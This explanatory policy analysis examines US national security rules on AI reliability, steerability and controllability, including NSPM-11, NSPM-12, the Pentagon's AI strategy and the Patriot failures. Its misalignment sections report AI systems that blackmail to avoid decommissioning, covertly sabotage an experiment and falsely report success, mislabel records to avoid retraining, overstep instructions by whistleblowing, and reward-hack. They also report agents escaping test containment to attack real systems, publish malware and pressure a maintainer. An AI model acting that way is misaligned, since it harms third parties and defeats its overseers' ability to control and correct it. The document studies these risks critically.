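# Government policy on AI reliability and controllability as a national security concern

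## What reliability and controllability mean in security policy

Governments want an artificial intelligence system to be reliable and controllable before they trust it with military or intelligence work. A reliable system does its job without failing, and a controllable one lets people monitor what it does and correct it when it goes wrong. Armed forces have long required the same of radars, missiles and flight computers. In the established process, engineers write down what the system must do, check the software against that list and run trials. This work is called assurance, and it includes both producing evidence that a system is fit for its intended use and deciding whether that evidence is enough.

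Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, do not fit this routine well, because nobody can determine what a large one will do by reading it. In a January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the current US administration's name for the Pentagon, nevertheless committed to giving its three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. It also told senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

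### Written software and trained networks

In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule. For example, an air defence program might flag an object as a missile if it flies faster than a certain speed and descends more steeply than a certain angle. The rule takes a line or two of code, which includes both numbers. An engineer who wants to know how the program will treat a fast aircraft diving towards its own base can read the rule and work out the answer on paper from the aircraft's speed and angle.

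A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that contains no such line. Numbers that describe the input (radar returns, pixels, pieces of text) enter the first layer, which multiplies them by stored numbers called parameters or weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. Each layer does the same until the last one produces an output such as "missile, 93 percent". Programmers write the arithmetic but do not choose the weights. They start with random ones, run the network on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and use an algorithm called backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. After many rounds they have a file of numbers that gives good answers on the examples.

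An engineer with access to the file can look at every weight in the network, but a single weight rarely stands for anything the engineer could name. The network's treatment of the diving aircraft depends on enormous numbers of weights acting together. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the largest networks have trillions of weights and concludes that predicting their behaviour across varied scenarios is prohibitively difficult. The engineer can run the network on the aircraft and see the result, but a slightly different aircraft may get a different answer. Large conventional programs can also behave unexpectedly, but a fault in one lies in a specific part of the code.

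In its October 2019 *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, judged traditional testing techniques insufficient for some learned systems, notably those that keep learning while in use. This was partly because engineers may be unable to define the conditions such a system is meant for. The board thought some verification was possible for "frozen" models, whose weights stay fixed after training, but expected even these to need new methods.

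### Four properties and two older principles

The main American text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June 2026. It binds the "national security enterprise": the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Besides setting them tasks and deadlines, it requires them to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to have four properties:

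- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed.

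Each definition includes a phrase that someone must specify for a particular system ("as required", "a level of performance", "a given set of objectives" and "as needed"), so the same system can pass or fail depending on what that person writes. A tester can measure reliability from outside by counting failures, but steerability as the White House defines it concerns *internal* behaviour, which nobody can determine just by inspecting a large network. In practice, most of the evidence for steerability will also have to come from the system's visible behaviour.

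Two of these properties have earlier counterparts in the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, based on the board's recommendations: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the "reliable" principle requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Pentagon must test and assure their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as they are in service. The "governable" principle requires engineers to build systems that fulfil their intended functions and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

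The 2020 concept of reliability covers only a system's defined uses, whereas robustness in NSPM-11 also applies beyond them. The broader concept better suits newer technology, because a general-purpose language model with three million users hardly has an explicit, well-defined use.

It is unclear whether the five principles still apply. The Pentagon files the announcement in a historical collection, and the January 2026 strategy requires the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. Defense One (2026) observed that the strategy does not mention ethical use. Neither the strategy nor NSPM-11 mentions the principles, so neither explicitly repeals them.

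### Switching off and putting right

The most concrete requirement of governability is the ability to switch a system off. Controllability demands more, because it requires continuous monitoring of both operation and outcomes, and some means of correction, of which shutdown is only one. An operator can shut a system down only after noticing that something is wrong, and noticing is likely to be the hard part when software sorts intelligence faster than its users can check it. Shutdown can also be as harmful as the fault, as when turning off an air defence battery leaves people unprotected. To correct a system and keep it in service, people have to know what is wrong with it and have a way to change it.

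Governability is the stricter requirement in one respect, because it names a specific capability, while "corrective action" could mean as little as filing a complaint with the supplier. Its full text also calls for systems that detect unintended consequences, but people often leave this part out when they restate it. For example, Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a set of guidelines from an organisation that proposes tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models, reduces governability to the ability to disengage or deactivate.

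The Defense Innovation Board considered recommending that the Pentagon design AI systems so that people can disable them completely, but decided against it. It explained in a footnote that the armed forces already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a stricter requirement for AI could constrain the armed forces. The board added that worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" are not unreasonable. Its final wording covered "human or automated" disengagement and singled out "escalatory" behaviour. The Pentagon dropped both phrases when it adopted the principle.

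### Misuse, corruption and intent

Three different worries tend to come up together in discussions of military AI. One is misuse, in which a person does something harmful or unlawful with a model that works as designed. NSPM-11 addresses a version of this by forbidding agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

An enemy can also corrupt an AI system. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office published a generative AI lexicon in September 2024 that describes two ways to do this. In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or alters training examples to influence what the model learns. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. NSPM-11 uses a separate term, "AI security", for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems.

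The remaining worry, and the subject here, is alignment, or whether the model does what its operators intend when no enemy is involved and the user means no harm. CNAS defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives; a misaligned system pursues some other objective. Misalignment overlaps with corruption, since a poisoned model and a misaligned one may behave alike and many of the same tools help detect both. But misalignment can arise from ordinary training, so keeping enemies out does not prevent it. It may also get worse as models improve, since a more capable targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find them more efficiently.

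Official vocabulary does not yet reflect this. The Chief Digital and AI Office's lexicon describes alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values" in what they do and produce. It lists alignment under ethics and governance, and data poisoning under security. The definition does not specify whose preferences count, which matters a good deal in defence work, where intelligence officers withhold information from colleagues without clearance and military planners deceive the enemy. A model could reflect the preferences of people in general and still be useless to these officers and planners. It could also match those preferences in conversation but pursue the wrong objective in a logistics plan. NSPM-11 does not use the word "alignment" in this sense, and its closest term is "steerability". The January strategy accepts "imperfect alignment" but does not define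 the term.

### The clock at Dhahran

Failures of the Patriot air defence system show that reliability and controllability can fail separately. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

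When the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed only the signals from an area around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate was a confirmed Scud, and the software discarded anything outside it. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimal, so the conversion lost a little with every tick. On GAO's figures the loss works out at roughly a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and it accumulated:

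| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100.

Israeli users warned the Army on 11 February that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. The system loses the target when the shift reaches 50 percent, and the shift grows in proportion to time, so a simple calculation gives a limit of 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They wrote a software correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February,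 the day after the attack.

Whether this was a failure of robustness or reliability depends on the conditions the system is judged against. The designers had expected a mobile system that would run for a few hours at a time against Soviet aircraft, and nothing in the audit suggests that the clock error mattered within those limits. The failure was therefore one of robustness relative to the design, but one of reliability relative to the job the Army had given the battery, and CNAS treats it as a reliability failure. Controllability failed as well. Patriots had no built-in recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones for fear of causing a shutdown, so nobody at the battery could see the drift. The crew had the off switch that governability requires, and restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero, but they did not know that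 they needed to do it.

GAO's staff could read the instructions that caused the Patriot's tracking error and redo the key calculations to check the repair. If a trained network had done the tracking, they would have had only a record of misses and a file of weights. The network's accuracy might also have fallen in unfamiliar conditions, but not necessarily in a straight line, so two figures from Israel would not have been enough to set a limit. The usual repair would be to retrain the network on new data, which changes many weights at once, so testers would have to recheck things that used to work. But readable code was not enough to prevent the Patriot failure. Its maintainers had found the fault and written the correction, yet 28 people died because the warning was vague and the software arrived late.

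### The shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 22 March, a missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. In April, another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded radio challenge, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had appeared to the crew to be working, and that British investigators also blamed the Patriot's firing doctrine, training and classification criteria, which were officially described as "wide" (The Register, 2004).

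People were involved in both decisions. The Washington Post (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), another panel of Pentagon advisers, found that identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries had too little information from other sensors. It also faulted the Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol and the Army's training of crews to trust the software, an approach that makes sense under heavy missile attack. But in this war the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With 60 fire units in the field, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a one-in-a-million error rate could be expected to produce a shootdown or two.

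As far as the published findings show, the software worked reliably and applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad for airspace full of friendly aircraft. The design was not robust to that change of setting. Controllability was weak for a different reason than at Dhahran. The crews could have held their fire, but they had little independent information and had been trained to trust the display. The board recommended more operator oversight and control. The problem has persisted since then, and it is not limited to the Patriot. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on American F/A-18s during a Houthi attack and shot one down. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

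A learned classifier might well have done better in 2003, because it could have weighed many more features of the Tornado's flight than a few broad criteria did. But a board of inquiry could not have inspected it and found that its criteria were too broad, and engineers could not have narrowed them by editing a line of code. A network could also have failed in a way the coded system could not. If every friendly aircraft in the training data answered the radio challenge, the network could have learned to treat any aircraft that did not answer as hostile. Trials with working equipment would not have revealed this error, which would first have appeared when a friendly aircraft's equipment failed. That would be misalignment in the strict sense, an objective that nobody chose. Giving the operators more control would still help, but they would have only the network's record in trials to tell them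 which cases to doubt, whereas crews can learn the written criteria of a coded system.

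## Why misaligned behaviour counts as a security risk, and who disputes its weight

In *Off Target*, CNAS argues that armed forces should treat misalignment, such as a network learning to treat silent aircraft as hostile, as a separate problem from ordinary unreliability, for three reasons. Greater capability usually helps an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one worse. Testers may also miss misalignment, because a system with the wrong objective can still behave correctly in tests. Finally, a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound, because it keeps pursuing the same wrong goal and may resist correction.

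Errors compound when they all go in the same direction. Suppose a program plans fuel deliveries for 100 convoys and misjudges each one by about a tonne. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out, and the total will typically be wrong by about 10 tonnes, the square root of 100. If the program always sends a tonne too little, the total will be 100 tonnes short.

These are differences of degree. The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran also grew steadily in one direction and would not have shown up in a short trial, yet nobody would call the battery misaligned. But CNAS thinks that a model able to recognise its own misalignment might conceal it from the people trying to correct it. The Patriot did nothing like this, and there is little precedent for it in conventional weapons software.

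### How a system learns the wrong objective

Misaligned behaviour can arise through reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. In an experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and gave it feedback on how well it grasped an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on camera, and the evaluators' approval reinforced this behaviour.

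In goal misgeneralisation, the score is correct, but the training examples do not separate the intended goal from something that happens to accompany it. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right instead of to the coin. The silent aircraft would be a mistake of this kind. CNAS suggests that a system trained for tactical success might similarly disregard the risk of escalation. A war game that stops when one side wins the battle would not train the system to account for what follows.

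Reward hacking has mattered more since late 2024, when developers began to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Earlier language models had learned mainly by predicting text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This makes the model better at the tasks, but also better at exploiting gaps in how its developer checks the work. CNAS also cites evidence that models which learn to cheat in one setting become more prone to sabotage and deception in others.

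### Experiments on blackmail, sabotage and false labels

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a set of experiments called "Agentic Misalignment". Its researchers gave leading models access to email in a simulated company. In one scenario, a model that faced decommissioning learned that an executive was having an affair. Models from several developers regularly used this information to blackmail the executive. Those models are now old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

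In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for other failures. They ran each scenario 20 times per tested model, using one AI model to simulate the surroundings and people and another to classify the results. In one scenario, managers at an AI laboratory have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, though all of them openly overrode the decision in some runs.

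Twenty runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Under the researchers' method for calculating error margins, 11 covert cases out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent. A model with no covert cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of about 16 percent, which would be far too high for an agent with access to military networks.

Another of their experiments is relevant to using AI to monitor AI. The researchers collected 18 records of a Claude model refusing an instruction to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to maintain a system for watching citizens. They asked other models whether the Claude model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. When told that developers would use "no" labels to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of 90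 calls. When the prompt reversed this consequence, the rate fell to 16.7 percent. Because the records were the same, the stated use of the labels must explain most of the difference.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 percent, but the model then gave no valid label in about three-quarters of calls, mostly because it declined to choose. Models from other developers mislabelled far less often, perhaps partly because the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Surveillance is one of these subjects, so an intelligence agency that used such a model to check its software could get answers that depended on how the agency planned to use the results.

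CNAS also lists inappropriate whistleblowing among the forms misalignment could take in security work. Lynch and colleagues found an example in a simulated fraud case, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a company founder's laptop to warn investors after the founder had told it to take no further action. Many people would sympathise with the model, but an agency could not give classified files to a model that might misread them and alert outsiders.

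### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents overcame both restrictions and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

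OpenAI considers reward hacking a primary cause. The agents were trying to pass the test by cheating, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Among the 898 tasks, there were 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they believed that the scoring software would also check their method. It did not, so their days of intrusion into another company's servers did not improve their scores.

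The errors compounded much as CNAS had warned, and people were slow to notice. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were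 in a simulation.

After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and reported a fourth incident, from January. It now sees two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Researchers restarted the model at various points in the record and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

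Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

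Some security specialists blame the OpenAI incident on poor engineering. In *AIPolitics 25*, Saunders quotes Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, calling it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". That fairly describes OpenAI's mistake, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents too. It fits the British case less well, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the agents had no barrier to break through. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

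American officials responded cautiously, while lawmakers called for stronger measures. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, including by ordering the company to shut the model down. Such a power might have shortened OpenAI's incident, but only after somebody had recognised it. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the incident showed why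 government agencies should take part in testing.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

Critics of the 2025 experiments called the scenarios unrealistic. Anthropic's researchers conceded that a deployed model was unlikely to encounter so many cues for bad behaviour at once, and CNAS accepts that misalignment had been more severe in experiments than in use. CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits the assurance a developer can offer about how the model will behave in more ordinary ones.

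One failure is enough to refute a claim that a model never shows misaligned behaviour, so it is a sound objection to certifying the model as safe. A commander cannot tell from it how often to expect the behaviour. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so their failure rates cannot be used to rank models or predict how they will behave in service. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

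The summer's incidents weaken the objection because the agents attacked real systems in situations that nobody had designed to provoke attacks. At least one case has also occurred outside testing. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, who had rejected its code.

Still, the summer's attacks all took place in hacking exercises with the usual protections reduced or removed, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings, but only from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. This should reassure most businesses much more than a military cyber unit, which would also be telling models to attack computers, probably with some of the same protections switched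 off. CNAS similarly expects security agencies to encounter these problems early, because they are the most likely users of models with advanced offensive cyber skills.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a Department of War strategy that accepts "imperfect alignment" as the lesser risk. Its argument assumes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. CNAS largely agrees, and calls the urgency of recent American policy appropriate. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also reports the view of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that the department has historically deployed too little AI.

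Hegseth next infers that "speed wins", and treats the pace of updates and the rate of adoption as decisive. He therefore orders measurements of how fast the department deploys AI, how much staff use it and what it does for their missions, but not of alignment. The strategy also does not estimate either risk, so its claim that one outweighs the other is a judgement that nobody can check against figures.

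Another premise is that models become "smarter and more robust every day", so an old model is a liability. Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. The evidence that newer models behave better is mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tests. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated incident, but Mythos 5 had scored slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in Anthropic's behaviour tests. The system card for Mythos 5.1, which sets out Anthropic's test results, reports that overall misaligned behaviour again got slightly worse.

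A model may also pose more risk even if it behaves better on average. According to the online summary *Section 4a*, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far. The model misbehaved less often but could do more damage when it did. If misbehaviour becomes half as frequent and three times as harmful, the expected harm rises by half. This supports a modified version of the first CNAS claim, in which greater capability can raise the danger even while alignment improves.

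Hegseth also lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring rules, as possible "blockers" to fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. He expects the department to learn from use instead, with feedback from operators within days. This is a sensible way to find faults that users can see and undo, such as an invented reference in a draft, which someone can correct and report. It works much less well for faults that look like success. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, although it had complete records of the run.

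Some failures may also be impossible to undo. CNAS singles out models that copy themselves to outside systems, where operators lose most of their means of control, and models that help train their successors and could pass on a flaw. Speed is most defensible where mistakes are easy to see and reverse, but the strategy pushes for it about as hard in combat planning as in office software.

The White House has since become somewhat more cautious. NSPM-11, issued in June, calls for rigorous testing as well as faster adoption. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the change partly to rogue behaviour by advanced models and disputes over the role of private firms. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the same memorandum as putting speed first, on the assumption that safety work can continue during deployment without delaying it. The text supports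 both readings, and which is more accurate depends largely on whether an agency may field a system before its tests are complete.

### Trust as the limit on adoption

CNAS challenges the strategy on its own terms by predicting that trust will replace capability as the main limit on adoption. Agencies have limited AI systems to restricted data, denied them authority to carry out plans and confined their cyber work to closed environments. Agencies lost little from these limits while the models were weak. As models improve, agencies give up more by keeping a good planning model away from command systems or a skilled hacking agent off the internet, but they can't safely connect either one until they are confident it is aligned.

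Events over the summer gave this prediction some support. According to OpenAI's account of preparing Astra for release, the company paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while still holding back some smaller runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and AISI cut off internal access to its most capable models. In each case misaligned behaviour caused delays, which the January strategy aims to reduce.

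However, limited trust has not stopped adoption in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon chose wide access to commercial models despite their imperfect alignment, and OpenAI went on to release Astra. The two sides partly mean different things by adoption. The strategy measures it largely by speed and use, which an organisation can increase without trusting a model very far. CNAS is concerned with how much authority a system receives, and expects the greatest military value to come from models that work unsupervised for long periods, conduct cyber operations and plan strategy. If CNAS is right, quick access to chatbots will not by itself put the United States ahead, because the Pentagon would still lack grounds for letting the models act on their own.

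## Which American offices are responsible for AI assurance

In the United States, the agency that wants to use an AI system generally decides for itself whether the system is fit for use. Other offices write policy, develop test methods or protect networks, and a few can step in during an emergency. Presidents Biden and Trump both left the decision with the agency but differed on what it should have to do first.

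### The Biden rules

The White House issued its *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. It covered the intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in a national security system, which roughly means a computer system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. The White House's companion *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the detailed rules.

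The framework banned nine uses of AI, most of them to protect civil rights. For example, agencies could not track people solely for exercising their right to free speech. Two bans dealt with reliability and control. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and supervision by trained staff, and they could not take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

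Other uses counted as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to interests such as national security, safety or civil liberties. Examples included classifying a person as a suspected terrorist and relying on AI alone to produce finished intelligence analysis. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

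An agency that wanted software to flag suspected terrorists had to write down the purpose, the expected benefit and the ways the software might fail, and check that the data suited the task. It then had to test the software in a realistic setting and train the people who would use it. Where practicable, a reviewer from outside the development team had to evaluate the software. If the tests did not confirm that the software would perform as intended, "the agency should not use the AI system".

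Each agency's chief AI officer was responsible for managing these risks but also for promoting AI, and could waive any of the steps for up to a year at a time. One permitted reason was that a step would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish a yearly total. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following the steps, so the Trump administration became responsible for enforcing them.

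### What NSPM-11 kept, dropped and added

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. The White House organised the new policy under four headings. "Adoption" and "adaptation" cover getting the most advanced commercial models to staff without delay and fitting those models to the staff's missions. "Assurance" contains the four required properties, a call for rigorous testing, and a ban on suppliers being able to disable systems the armed forces depend on. "Accountability" makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

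Some of the Biden policy survived. Agencies must still test AI, train staff and review their guidance every year, and research on making AI trustworthy remains a priority. The new requirements are broader in one way: the four properties apply to all AI that agencies adopt. Most of the framework's required steps applied only to high-impact uses. NSPM-11 also added a plan for an AI test range and a set of standard test methods.

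NSPM-11 dropped the high-impact category and its required steps, including the independent reviewer, the yearly inventory of high-impact uses and the published count of waivers. It also does not repeat the bans on untested casualty estimates and on removing humans from nuclear decisions, although other laws or policies may still cover them. It does not specify what an agency should do if a system fails. It also does not require testing before use, so an agency that fielded a model first and tested it later would not clearly be breaking the rules.

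The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to NSPM-11 within days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. It also criticises a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens have these protections too. EPIC is mainly concerned with rights, but its complaint about missing procedures applies equally to reliability and controllability.

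The administration argues that the old rules slowed the armed forces. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers. The first charge has some basis, as the framework directed chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in their governance bodies. But the requirement for realistic testing before use, which was not ideological, was also dropped. The second charge does not fit the text well, because NSM-25 called for procurement changes that would give the government access to a wide range of AI systems.

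Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are less critical than EPIC in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and mainly doubts that this White House will carry out the policy. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Biden sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, while Trump has brought it in-house. Nguyen overstates the difference. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, tested commercial models for dangerous capabilities under NSM-25, but that memorandum expressly left each agency to evaluate AI for its own national security uses.

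### The documents due in September and October

NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents. Besides a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, due on 3 September 2026, these are the ones most relevant to assurance:

| Document | Who must produce it | Due in 2026 | Named reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI use in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director | 3 September | None |
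| Classified annex | Not stated | 3 September | None |
| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget director | 3 September | None |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October | Science adviser, budget director, national cyber director and national security adviser |
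| Standard TEVV methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Science adviser and national cyber director |
| AI training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of War | 3 October | None |

Some of these documents may never become public. The annex is meant to be secret, and officials have to publish the test methods only "where appropriate", so the lack of a public version would not prove that they had missed a deadline. NSM-25 had directed departments to make their AI guidance public as far as feasible.

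The policy on AI use in national security systems probably matters most. NSPM-11 requires it to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's rules for ordinary government systems. Those rules still have a high-impact category and require testing before deployment, so the new policy could restore much of what EPIC says is missing. Without the new policy, national security systems would have no obvious government-wide replacement for the Biden framework, although agencies' own rules presumably stay in force until the agencies change them.

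The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the policy was due a month before the risk strategy and test methods it would presumably draw on. NSPM-11 requires agencies to update their rules once the September guidance is out, but does not expressly require them to use the later test methods.

The risk strategy may also turn out to be mostly about security. Its stated purpose is to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of important AI systems, the usual aims of computer security. A misaligned planning model could meet all three if its data stayed secret, nobody tampered with its weights and it ran on time. The NSA is a sensible choice to help write the strategy and test methods, since it has cleared technical staff and long experience with classified systems. But its work on protecting systems has mostly been about keeping adversaries out, and showing that a model is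 pursuing the right objective requires different evidence.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" broadly enough to cover accidental malfunctions as well as attacks. But the term appears only in the list of definitions, and no public provision of the memorandum assigns incident response to anyone.

### Who can order a system off

A week later, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of national security systems. It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which issues security directives that agencies must obey. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Its four members act through the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, and through a deputy to the NSA director.

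When the committee knows of or reasonably suspects an information security threat, vulnerability or risk, it can direct an agency to take "any lawful action" with the affected system, which would presumably include disconnecting an AI model. The NSA director can issue a similar emergency directive if the threat is substantial, or if intelligence shows that an adversary has the ability and intent to attack.

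These powers would probably cover agents that broke into other computers, as OpenAI's did in July. They would be harder to use against a program that sent every convoy a tonne too little fuel, because that error doesn't threaten the security of information. NSPM-12 also forbids implementation measures that "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities. Read literally, this could protect any AI tool that an operation relies on, even if someone urgently needs to turn it off.

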